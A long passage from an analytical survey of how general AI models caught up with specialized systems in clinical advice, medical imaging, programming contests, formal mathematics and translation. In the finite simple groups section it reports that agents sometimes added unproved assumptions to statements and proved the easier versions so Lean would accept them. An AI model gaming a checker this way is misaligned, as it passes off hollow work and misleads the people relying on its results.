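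It still won, on questions from the same benchmark where it had trailed badly in the NYU study. Some of the disagreement must come from the grading or from how the researchers used the tool. In the NYU study, AI models checked HealthBench answers against fixed criteria, while in the other, specialists chose which of two answers they preferred. A specialist may value a well-sourced answer even if it leaves out items on a checklist.

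Typing questions in by hand may also have lowered OpenEvidence's scores. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested clinical products by hand and through APIs, and the scores by hand were lower in every case where they had both. They ran the two sets of tests at slightly different times, so updates to the products may account for some of the gap.

NOHARM comes closest to settling the dispute, because its cases came from neither product's users. They are real requests for advice that doctors at an academic medical center had sent to specialists. The researchers wrote ten variants of each of 100 cases, and 29 physicians rated how helpful or harmful each plausible action would be. A system makes a severe error if it recommends something very harmful or leaves out something vital. In the July 2026 version, OpenEvidence and three other clinical tools made severe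 errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so the researchers tried a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations. The prompt improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse, but the clinical tools stayed ahead. This study is better evidence for a specialist lead than the study of OpenEvidence's own questions, because OpenEvidence chose neither the cases nor the graders. It tested advice on managing a patient, and a tool could do well at that and still give less readable answers to quick questions.

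In mid-2026, clinical tools therefore led general models on some of the work doctors give them, even though general models had passed them on exams. On OpenEvidence's own questions, that lead was just over five months old in early December. Ansari and colleagues have since run newer general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same 620 questions. They left out OpenEvidence, so their results don't show whether it is still ahead.

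### Medical images

For medical images, whether general models can match medical ones depends on whether a hospital can do some training of its own. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared general models with medical models from the same families, such as Gemma 3 and MedGemma. Without further training, the medical models were about 7 points more accurate (margin of error 1 to 12 points) in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image, such as whether a scan shows a tumor. In diagnosis, where a model only has to name the disease in an image, they led by about 4 points, which is within the margin of error.

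The researchers then lightly adapted the general models using training images from each dataset, leaving most parameters unchanged. The adapted models beat the unadapted medical ones by about 9 points in visual question answering and 18 in diagnosis. On chest X-rays, the general models rose from 50.4%, where guessing would score 50%, to 84.5%, close to the best medical model. On one set of eye photographs, 364 training images were enough to reach 77.9%, against 75.9% for the best medical model. The test had only 56 images, so this is effectively a tie.

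This comparison was uneven because only the general models had trained on images from the dataset. A general model adapted to read chest X-rays has also become a specialist, so the result doesn't show when general models caught up with specialized ones. It does suggest that a hospital with a few hundred labeled images may not need a model with broad medical training. When both kinds of model got the same light training on image types that the medical models had not been trained on before, the general models still led by about 6 points in visual question answering, though the margin of error extended down to zero. The main comparisons leave out the case that should favor medical models most, in which both kinds train on image types already covered by the medical model's earlier training.

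## Programming contests: a hand-built method overtaken by its maker's next model

In a programming contest, entrants write programs to solve short puzzles, and a server checks whether each program gives the right answers on hidden tests within a time limit, often a few seconds. Codeforces, a website that runs such contests, gives each entrant a rating that rises and falls with their results, much like a chess rating.

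On 2 February 2022, DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* introduced the first AI system to reach the level of a typical contest entrant. Li, Choi and colleagues trained AlphaCode from scratch on 715 GB of public code, then on about 13,000 past contest problems (*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022). Most of the programs it wrote were wrong, so it wrote up to millions for each problem, ran them on the examples in the problem statement and discarded the roughly 99% that failed. A second model then generated more test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the remaining programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten. Programs from large groups were more likely to be correct because correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

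AlphaCode placed in the top 54.3% on average across ten simulated contests, with an estimated rating of 1238. AlphaCode 2, which came out of Google's Gemini project in December 2023, added a model to score candidate solutions. According to The Decoder's *AlphaCode 2 is the hidden champion of Google's Gemini project*, it solved 43% of 77 recent problems, nearly twice as many as the original. That put it at about the 85th percentile.

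DeepMind's specialists led general models for between 31 and 35 months, far longer than any lead in finance or medicine that has ended. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a rating of only 808. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1, a general model trained to reason at length before answering, had reached 1673, or the 89th percentile. OpenAI's percentiles are only roughly comparable with DeepMind's, because the two companies used different groups of entrants. DeepMind put a rating of 1238 above 72% of users, while OpenAI put 1258 above only 62%. But OpenAI's next model, o3, reached the 99.8th percentile in December 2024, which leaves little doubt that general models had overtaken the specialists by then.

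### How o1-ioi chose its answers

OpenAI also turned o1 into a specialist, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for school students. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem consists of subtasks, such as a version with small inputs, and entrants get credit for every subtask they solve. They can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

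OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes what the company added to o1:

1. It continued o1's reinforcement learning, or training by reward, with an emphasis on hard programming problems.
2. It split each problem into its subtasks and gave the model a separate version of the problem for each one.
3. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
4. The model also wrote code to generate 256 test inputs per subtask and to check that they were valid. The system grouped programs whose outputs matched on all of them.
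5. It scored each group using a learned scoring function, with penalties for failing tests and for earlier submissions from the same group. OpenAI tuned the penalties on problems from previous years.
6. It submitted the best program for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest. Once it had solved an easier subtask, it could discard programs for harder ones that gave different answers on the easier inputs.

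OpenAI measured what these additions were worth on Codeforces:

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1 with extra training on code | 1807 |
| The same, without programs that failed the public tests | 2092 |
| Full o1-ioi | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

The full system scored 541 points higher than o1, and only 134 of those points came from the extra training. More than half of the gain came from discarding programs that failed the public tests, the simplest part of the selection method.

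At the IOI itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have scored 156, so the system's selection method added 57 points. When OpenAI raised the limit from 50 to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The system had generated enough good programs for a gold medal, but its selection method left some of them out of the 50 it submitted for each problem.

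### How o3 did without most of these steps

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, and it scored 395.64 within the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem. o3 wrote 1,024 programs for each problem, which was not divided into subtasks. OpenAI submitted the 50 programs on which o3 had spent the most computation, without grouping them first.

Part of the explanation is that o3 had learned to check its own work. Suppose the task is to find the best pair among 100,000 items. A brute-force program, which tries every pair, is easy to write correctly but far too slow for the contest. o3 often wrote one alongside its fast program, ran both on small random inputs and compared the answers. If they differed, the fast program probably had a bug, and o3 could fix it before answering. In one example OpenAI published, o3 tested its program on random strings of up to four letters.

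According to OpenAI, o3 developed this check during reinforcement learning, without anyone designing it. Training probably made checking more common because it rewarded correct programs, and attempts that included a check more often produced them. This check is also better than grouping, because a large group of programs can share the same mistake, while a brute-force solution is usually simple enough to trust.

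Newer general models also try to check their answers by brute force. The Chinese-language NetEase article *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes an informal test from that November. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on a hard problem for over seven minutes, then replied with a command to write a brute-force program and test its guess. The testers had turned off its tools for that attempt, so the command never ran and Claude gave no solution.

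o1-ioi competed in September 2024, and OpenAI published o3's score on the same problems in February 2025, so the specialist's lead lasted about five months. On Codeforces it lasted only about three, because OpenAI had announced a rating for o3 in December. The public never had access to o1-ioi, so there is no release date to count from.

### Was this a general model beating a specialist?

OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning had removed the need for hand-built selection, which is a strong claim to base on a comparison of its own systems. o1-ioi was an adapted general model, so the result shows a newer general model beating an older one that had extra training and a scaffold. OpenAI also paid attention to contest programming while developing o3, and tracked the model's progress on a set of Codeforces problems during training.

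The comparison also changed too many things at once. o3 had much more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version of o3 that took the IOI test had newer training data than the one OpenAI had tested on Codeforces. OpenAI doesn't report running o3 with o1-ioi's selection method, which might have raised o3's score further. On Codeforces, o3 still relied on a learned scoring function to choose among more than 1,000 programs per problem.

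In *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming*, Saengja, who won a bronze medal at the IOI in 2013, makes the more modest argument that o1-ioi's score with 10,000 submissions showed that the ability was already in the model, and that further training brought it out. The scores fit this well, since o3 beat o1-ioi by 183 points when both had 50 submissions but by only 33 when o1-ioi had 10,000. o3 probably gained mostly in reliability, which the hand-built steps were meant to provide.

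### Independent tests and later contests

An outside evaluation was less favorable to the general models of early 2025. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collected 584 problems as contests took place, so that models could not have seen the solutions. Every model tested scored 0% on the hard problems, those rated above 3000. The best, o4-mini-high, had an overall rating of 2116, while OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini.

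The two ratings differ largely because Zheng and colleagues gave the model one attempt and no way to run code, whereas OpenAI allowed several attempts and a terminal. When Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini ten attempts at a lower reasoning setting, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334. They suspect that tools account for most of the remaining gap. A general model's contest rating therefore depends heavily on simple scaffolding, such as extra attempts and a terminal, even when nobody has built it for contests.

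Zheng and colleagues' result on hard problems is closer to OpenAI's own than it appears. They didn't test o3, but OpenAI's paper lists o3's results problem by problem. With up to ten submissions per problem, o3 solved only 3 of the 22 problems rated above 3000. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) also found that general models performed below the top level. On past IOI problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned five bronze medals and one silver.

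Within months, general models were competing with the best humans:

| Contest | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI system | Gold-medal score, behind five of 330 humans |
| ICPC World Finals 2025, for university teams | GPT-5 and an experimental OpenAI model | 12 of 12 problems, enough for first place |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems, enough for second place |
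| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025, heuristic division | OpenAI model | Second place |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, heuristic division | OpenAI system | First place |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, algorithm division | OpenAI system | First place, 5 of 5 problems |

The Gemini result comes from Google DeepMind (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that GPT-5 solved 11 of the ICPC problems and the experimental model solved the last. OpenAI says it didn't train its systems specifically for these contests. It isn't always clear, though, whether a model is general or specialized. Heise's *AI loses in coding duel* calls the model that came second at AtCoder in 2025 "specially adapted", while Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) describes it as an internal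 model trained to be especially good at reasoning.

AtCoder's 2026 finals, held in July, are the best evidence that general models no longer need an elaborate scaffold. The heuristic division asks entrants for the best solution they can find to an open-ended problem, and the organizers chose one they hoped would favor humans. In the algorithm division, which requires exact solutions, OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points and the best human scored 4,300. Two of the five problems were not solved by any of the 12 human finalists. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that let it use more computation. It needed about three hours for one of the hardest problems, and Minaiev said OpenAI's systems couldn't have solved most of the set six months earlier.

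The test in November 2026 suggests that the old weakness on hard problems has also shrunk. Zheng and colleagues had found models particularly poor at game theory and other problems that require spotting a single insight. The November problem was a game between two players, and only the winner of a 519-person Codeforces round had solved it, after 109 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in under 13 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in under 16. Both programs matched a brute-force solution on 10,000 small cases, although the testers didn't submit the programs to Codeforces. The models also had only this problem to solve, whereas the contestants had seven.

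A model can still do badly when it gets only one attempt. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), GPT-5.5 had an advantage over human contestants on only one of three IOI tasks. It worked at medium effort and could not revise its answers, while the contestants had five hours and could submit up to 50 times per task.

### Hand-built selection around weaker models

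While OpenAI was dropping hand-built selection, other developers found it useful for catching up. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) built a system that sampled many solutions from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight general model, then grouped and ranked them. The system reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems, a first for an open-weight model.

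Members of the same team at NVIDIA then built a specialized model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, by fine-tuning the company's own open-weight model. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) reports that it scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI problems. The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). NVIDIA ran the model during the contest under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants, but the organizers didn't supervise the run. The model used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips.

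Much of that score came from the scaffold. In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote 200 programs per problem, and the scaffold submitted 10 that differed from one another. It then showed the model the scores and some of the earlier programs before the next round. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the specialist scored 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five. The team compressed the model for the live contest because they judged that more attempts would help more than better ones. Compression cut its single-attempt score from 59.4% to 52.8% but made it 3.7 times as fast.

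For the fifth and last round, they brought back a method much like o1-ioi's, with 1,000 programs, test inputs written by the model and a script to rank the results. This may not have helped, because the live score is within the normal range of the standard scaffold, which handles the fifth round like the other four. In five later runs, that scaffold averaged 521.7, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8.

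The specialized model was fine-tuned on solutions written by GLM-5.2, an open-weight general model. With a single attempt per problem, GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% on the 2025 IOI, higher than the specialized model. The team doesn't report running GLM-5.2 in the same scaffold, which might have raised its score. They also didn't compare their system with a frontier model on the 2026 problems, so its win over the best human doesn't show that specialized systems have regained a lead over general models.

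## Mathematics: from dedicated proof systems to general models with a proof checker

General models caught up with specialized systems on olympiad problems in July 2025, working in ordinary language. They took about six months longer to catch up at writing proofs that a computer can check.

Lean is the usual language for computer-checked proofs. A Lean proof spells out every definition, assumption and step, including steps that an author writing for people would skip as obvious. A small program, the kernel, then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The test requires no mathematical judgment, so a computer can run it on a proof of any length, and nobody has to trust the proof's author. An author can fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but the proof is incomplete until every placeholder is gone.

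Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a person still has to. The software can also have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that one bug, since fixed, made a bogus proof of the theorem look valid. Running a second, independently written checker reduces that risk.

### Olympiad problems

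The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of them and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. They didn't work under contest conditions, because experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the systems then needed two to three days of computing.

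AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, while AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for the other problems. AlphaProof was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to prove or disprove millions of practice statements, which another model had translated into Lean. Lean checked every attempt, and its checks determined the rewards, so AlphaProof could progress to harder statements without anyone grading its answers. During the contest it also trained on variations of the problems it was trying to solve, which helps explain why it needed days.

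A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold. Deep Think is a mode in which Google's general model explores several lines of reasoning at once. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the official problems, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and finished within the 4.5-hour time limit. IMO coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria as the students'. The 2024 and 2025 problems were different, so the medals are a better comparison than the points. About 8% of contestants win gold, and half win a medal.

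The winning version of Deep Think was a general model, but Google had adapted it. The company trained it further by reinforcement learning, using data on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. It also gave the model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general tips on IMO problems to its instructions. Luong and Lockhart don't report how Gemini would have done without these additions.

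Other evidence suggests that the extra training wasn't essential. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate gold-medal result on the 2025 problems by Huang and Yang, who used a scaffold designed to work with any model. July 2025 is therefore a reasonable parity date, which gives the specialists a lead of about 12 months. The specialists hadn't fallen behind by then, since Harmonic's specialist system, Aristotle, also reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems.

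### Why specialists led for longer in Lean

A model that can solve a problem in ordinary language may be unable to write the solution in Lean. Kung and colleagues, most of them at Google, showed this with Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems that experts had translated into Lean. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved only 7 of them with 128 attempts at each. When the researchers gave it a correct proof in ordinary language and asked only for a translation, it still succeeded on just 7. A single mistake makes a whole Lean proof fail, and the model rarely wrote a long one without mistakes.

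Developers of specialized systems dealt with this by training models on Lean proofs. AlphaProof was one such prover, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle followed in 2025. According to Kung and colleagues, Aristotle and version 1.5 of Seed-Prover also rely on general language models, which reason in ordinary language while specialized models write the Lean code.

AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom Math, had the best result, scoring 120 out of 120 in December 2025 on the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. ZenML, which publishes case studies of AI systems, reports that the best human scored 110 and the best language model working in ordinary language scored 103. ZenML describes AxiomProver as a set of foundation models trained further with reinforcement learning on Lean data, which learned to break goals into parts and to backtrack. Schneidman, Xin and Cummins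 (2026), of Axiom, confirm that the company trains its own models.

Training on Lean also has drawbacks. *Ax-Prover* (2025) argues that it narrows a model's abilities, so that the model can no longer use outside tools or work with a person. And because Lean's library changes, a trained prover may keep using outdated theorem names, such as one the library replaced in March 2025.

### General models that check and repair their own proofs

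General models caught up in January 2026 without any training as provers. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a scaffold that lets a general model work on Lean proofs the way a coding agent works on software. With Claude Opus 4.5 as its main model, the scaffold solved all 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam exam. Trained provers had led for about 18 months, counting from AlphaProof's silver medal in July 2024, but AxiomProver's lead on this exam had lasted about a month.

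Both systems solved all 12 problems, so their scores don't show which is stronger. The specialist, AxiomProver, was faster, with a reported total of 2,682 minutes compared with 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent. One problem alone took Numina-Lean-Agent 34 hours.

In June 2026, LEAP solved the same 12 problems in 822 minutes. Differences in models and settings make the times only roughly comparable. LEAP is the scaffold that Kung and colleagues built around Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no further training. It works on one goal at a time:

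1. The model drafts a proof in ordinary language and translates it into Lean.
2. Lean checks the translation. If it finds errors, the model reads the error messages and repairs the proof. It can also search Lean's library for useful theorems.
3. If repairs fail, the model decomposes the goal into smaller results, or lemmas. To prove that n³ − n is always divisible by 6, for example, it could propose one lemma for divisibility by 2 and another for divisibility by 3.
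4. The model writes a Lean sketch that proves the goal on the assumption that the lemmas are true. Lean checks the sketch, which may use "sorry" only for the lemmas.
5. A language model reviews the plan and rejects it if the lemmas are irrelevant or no easier than the goal.
6. LEAP adds the lemmas to a shared record and returns to the first step with each one. A goal can have several competing plans, and LEAP needs to complete only one of them.

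Kung and colleagues compared LEAP with other systems on Lean-IMO-Bench. The first two systems in the table had 128 attempts at each problem, and the others had two longer runs.

| System | What writes the Lean | Basic problems solved (of 30) | Advanced problems solved (of 30) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Specialized model | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model, no scaffold | 6 | 1 | 12% |
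| Hilbert | Goedel-Prover-V2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 2 | 22% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 7 | 33% |
| Aristotle | Specialized model | 23 | 6 | 48% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5, advised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 13 | 60% |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 17 | 70% |

Kung and colleagues describe the improvement as "from under 10% to 70%". The lower figure fits Gemini's average success rate on a single attempt, about 2%, but not its 12% over 128 attempts. The gain is large by either measure, and it came entirely from the scaffold. Numina-Lean-Agent's scaffold achieved less than half as much with the same model.

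The researchers also tested LEAP with parts removed. Without the shared record, LEAP couldn't reuse a lemma proved for one plan in another, and its score fell from 70% to 57%. Without the reviewer, it failed eight times on a Putnam problem that the full system had solved within two runs. In one failed run, it unfolded the definitions in a goal, folded them back up, and proposed the original goal as a new lemma. Lean accepted this because the reasoning was valid, even though it was useless.

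The most informative test compared how the two kinds of model respond to error messages. Gemini solved 20% of the basic problems with 128 separate attempts, and 37% with one attempt and up to 20 rounds of repair. The specialized Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 10% with separate attempts and 7% with repair. It was trained to write proofs, but repairing a proof also requires a model to interpret errors, keep track of a long exchange and change its approach. General training covers these skills because they are useful in many tasks.

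This suggests a way for a general model to catch up in any domain with an exact checker. The model doesn't need to be right the first time, because the checker rejects every wrong answer and often shows where the mistake is. In programming contests, o3 had similarly benefited from testing its programs against brute-force solutions, but those tests covered only small inputs, whereas Lean checks the whole proof. The approach takes extra computing time, and it wouldn't work for Bridgewater's document sorting, where only an investor can judge whether an answer is right.

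The comparison is limited because the team that built LEAP also built the benchmark, and didn't run AlphaProof or AxiomProver on it. LEAP solved 40 of the 46 problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but only 2 of the 14 in geometry, which is hard to express in Lean without special tools. Aristotle solved only one of the geometry problems. AlphaGeometry 2, which was built for geometry, wasn't included, so a specialized system may still be ahead in that field.

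### Open problems and the remaining value of specialized parts

Contest problems have known solutions, so open problems are a harder test. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) tested AlphaProof Nexus, which combines general models with a specialized prover, on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. A basic agent that alternated between a language model and Lean solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones. At least on these problems, the specialized parts saved money but did not help the system solve more of them.

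LEAP later proved the same nine Erdős problems without seeing the earlier proofs or searching the web. Of the 353 problems in the set, Kung and colleagues tried it on only these nine, which they already knew AI could solve, so the result doesn't show how many of the others it would have solved.

General models have also solved open problems without a specialized prover. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming general-purpose model had solved the planar unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946 (Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026)). Ken Ono, a mathematician at Axiom, called Axiom's work "complementary, but different" because the company aims to publish readable papers together with Lean proofs. That difference had narrowed by September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and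 wrote out its results in Lean (Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026)).

### Fermat's Last Theorem: a general model

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024, mathematicians began writing a proof in Lean, a project they expected to take years. Dozens of Claude agents completed a Lean proof in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026. Their proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Lean's main library.

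Anthropic says the agents ran on a general-purpose internal research model roughly comparable to its Claude Fable 5.1. The result is therefore evidence of what a general model can do with a scaffold. People outside Anthropic couldn't use that model, but a smaller experiment suggests that some of this work can be done without it. In three days, Anthropic researchers used the same scaffold and three personal Claude subscriptions to write a Lean proof that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

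A group that includes researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab built the scaffold, Prove2Me (2026). Like LEAP, it keeps a graph of statements and the results they depend on, so that agents can see what still needs proving. It also keeps a plain-language description of each theorem, which helps agents find and reuse earlier work. Agents had failed without Prove2Me because they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively.

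Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people sometimes suggested priorities during the run, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents relied more on earlier human work. They followed a published version of Wiles's argument, built on Lean's main library and adapted 106 files from two human projects. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false statements early. Two independent checkers then verified the finished proof, and one confirmed that its statement of the theorem matched the one in Lean's main library.

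### Finite simple groups: an undisclosed mix of models

On 26 October 2026, Axiom released a Lean proof, more than three times as long, of the theorem that classifies all finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem gives a complete list of them. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean.

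The main weakness of automatic checking showed in some cases when agents added an unproved assumption to a statement and proved the easier version. Lean accepted these proofs because the reasoning was valid. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on such assumptions, according to the Chinese-language article *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). Progress stalled again when the remaining tasks were too large, so staff split them up and required agents to explain how the pieces would fit together.

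The work also exposed errors in the published proof, and Axiom listed 34 of them as noteworthy. The most serious was in a 1986 argument by John Walter, which assumed that a certain operation on a family of groups always produced groups from the same family. The agents found a counterexample. Axiom consulted two experts, and the agents then proved a new result that got around the gap. The agents did much more than translate the proof, though human experts supplied the idea for the new route.

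It's much harder to tell whether specialized or general models produced the proof. AxiomProver coordinated the agents, but they ran on a changing mix of models that Axiom hasn't named. The mix could include Axiom's own trained provers, general models from other companies, or both. The proof shows that a specialized company and its scaffold succeeded, but it isn't evidence that specialized models are ahead of general ones.

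The length of the proof also doesn't show that Axiom's system is stronger than Anthropic's, because the two companies worked on different theorems and Axiom used far more human help. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors, including mathematicians, and the agents started from a detailed plan. About 1.2 million lines came from an earlier project on the same theorem. In November, Axiom followed up with *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a translation of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. To show that specialized systems have regained their lead, someone would have to give a general model and a trained prover the same theorem, scaffold and amount of human help.

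## Translation: a lead of years, tracked by a yearly contest

Dedicated translation systems led general models for about five years, longer than any lead that has ended in finance, medicine, programming or mathematics. The lead is fairly easy to date because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has used human judges to compare translation systems nearly every year since 2006. In recent years the organizers have also run general models on the same texts.

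### How WMT scores and ranks systems

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest. The organizers chose recent texts, such as news articles from that February, so that models were unlikely to have trained on them. Teams submitted 36 systems, and the organizers added 24 more, including general models and three unnamed commercial translators. They gave every general model the same plain prompt, with no sample translations.

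Sixty systems were too many for people to judge, so automatic measures picked about 18 for each language pair. For most pairs, raters marked each error in a passage as minor or major, then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. A system's score was its average over all passages.

Small differences between scores can be due to chance, so each system gets a range of ranks. In Czech to Ukrainian, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.9, GPT-4.1 scored 92.1 and Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 91.8. Gemini was significantly better than Tencent's system, but GPT-4.1 wasn't significantly different from either. Gemini therefore ranks 1–2, GPT-4.1 ranks 1–3 and Tencent's system ranks 2–3. Systems with overlapping ranges form a cluster, and every system in the top cluster counts as a winner for that language pair.

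### From neural translation to general models

Neural networks took over machine translation around 2016, when Google began moving Google Translate to them. Developers trained these systems from scratch on millions of sentences paired with human translations.

The first general language models translated far worse than specialized systems. In February 2019, OpenAI reported that GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU on an English-to-French translation test. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-3 scored about 33 on the same test in May 2020, while the best dedicated system that OpenAI listed scored about 46. In the 2023 contest, GPT-4 was among the best systems in some of the 14 translation directions, alongside commercial translators.

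General models took the overall lead in 2024. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 9 of 11 language pairs. The best submitted system, the specialist Unbabel-Tower70B, won 8, so the two must have tied on at least six.

The general models' advantage was clearer in 2025. Among machine systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 14 of 16 language pairs, and it matched or beat the human translations in 10 of those. GPT-4.1 was the best machine system in Egyptian Arabic. A specialized system finished alone at the top only in English to Chinese. Gemini reasoned before answering, though, and using it to translate the test set cost $251, compared with $32 for GPT-4.1.

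Commercial translators had fallen well behind by then. Only one of the three, which the organizers call ONLINE-B, scored well enough on the automatic measures to be rated by humans, and it did so in only 6 of the 16 language pairs. Its best result was joint third in Serbian.

### Specialists do worst in languages with little text

The 2025 scores suggest that specialists do not keep their lead longest in less common languages, even though general models have been trained on little text in them. The table shows translations from English, and its specialists are fine-tuned language models.

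| Into | Best general model | Best specialist | ONLINE-B | Human translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.9 | 88.4 | – | 82.1 |
| Italian | 79.4 | 79.4 | – | – |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 89.2 |
| Czech | 88.7 | 87.1 | – | 84.5 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 72.6 | 60.2 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 87.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 91.1 | 67.2 | 92.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 78.5 |
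| Maasai | 9.8 | 4.8 | – | 9.6 |

Specialists were within 2 points of the best general model in the first four languages, but 6 points behind in Estonian and 14 in Icelandic. One likely reason is that most specialists are small. A small base model has learned less about a rare language than a frontier model has, and fine-tuning can't make up for this if there are few translations to train on. No system was useful for Maasai, and many produced Swahili instead. Even the human translation scored below 10, so the Maasai ratings may be unreliable.

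Tuning a general model for translation can make it worse in some languages. In Egyptian Arabic, Cohere's general model Command A scored 74.0, but a version the company had tuned for translation scored 34.6. The tuned version beat the original by 6 points in Czech and by about 2 in Italian and Ukrainian. According to Kocmi and colleagues, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. The tuning may have made Command A more likely to do the same, although they don't test this.

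### How long the lead lasted

The count starts in February 2019, when OpenAI showed that GPT-2 was far behind specialized translation systems. OpenAI tested GPT-2 on French, but the model is very unlikely to have done better in Estonian.

| Languages | Start of the lead | Parity date | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced | February 2019 | December 2023 for some pairs, November 2024 for most | 4 years 10 months to 5 years 9 months |
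| Estonian | February 2019 | November 2025 at the latest | At most 6 years 9 months |
| Bhojpuri | May 2022 at the earliest | November 2025 at the latest | At most 3 years 6 months |

Estonian and Bhojpuri were new to the 2025 test, so general models may have caught up in those languages before then. Bhojpuri has a later start because Google Translate didn't support it until May 2022. Because dedicated systems need text to learn from, they came late to some languages and had little time to lead.

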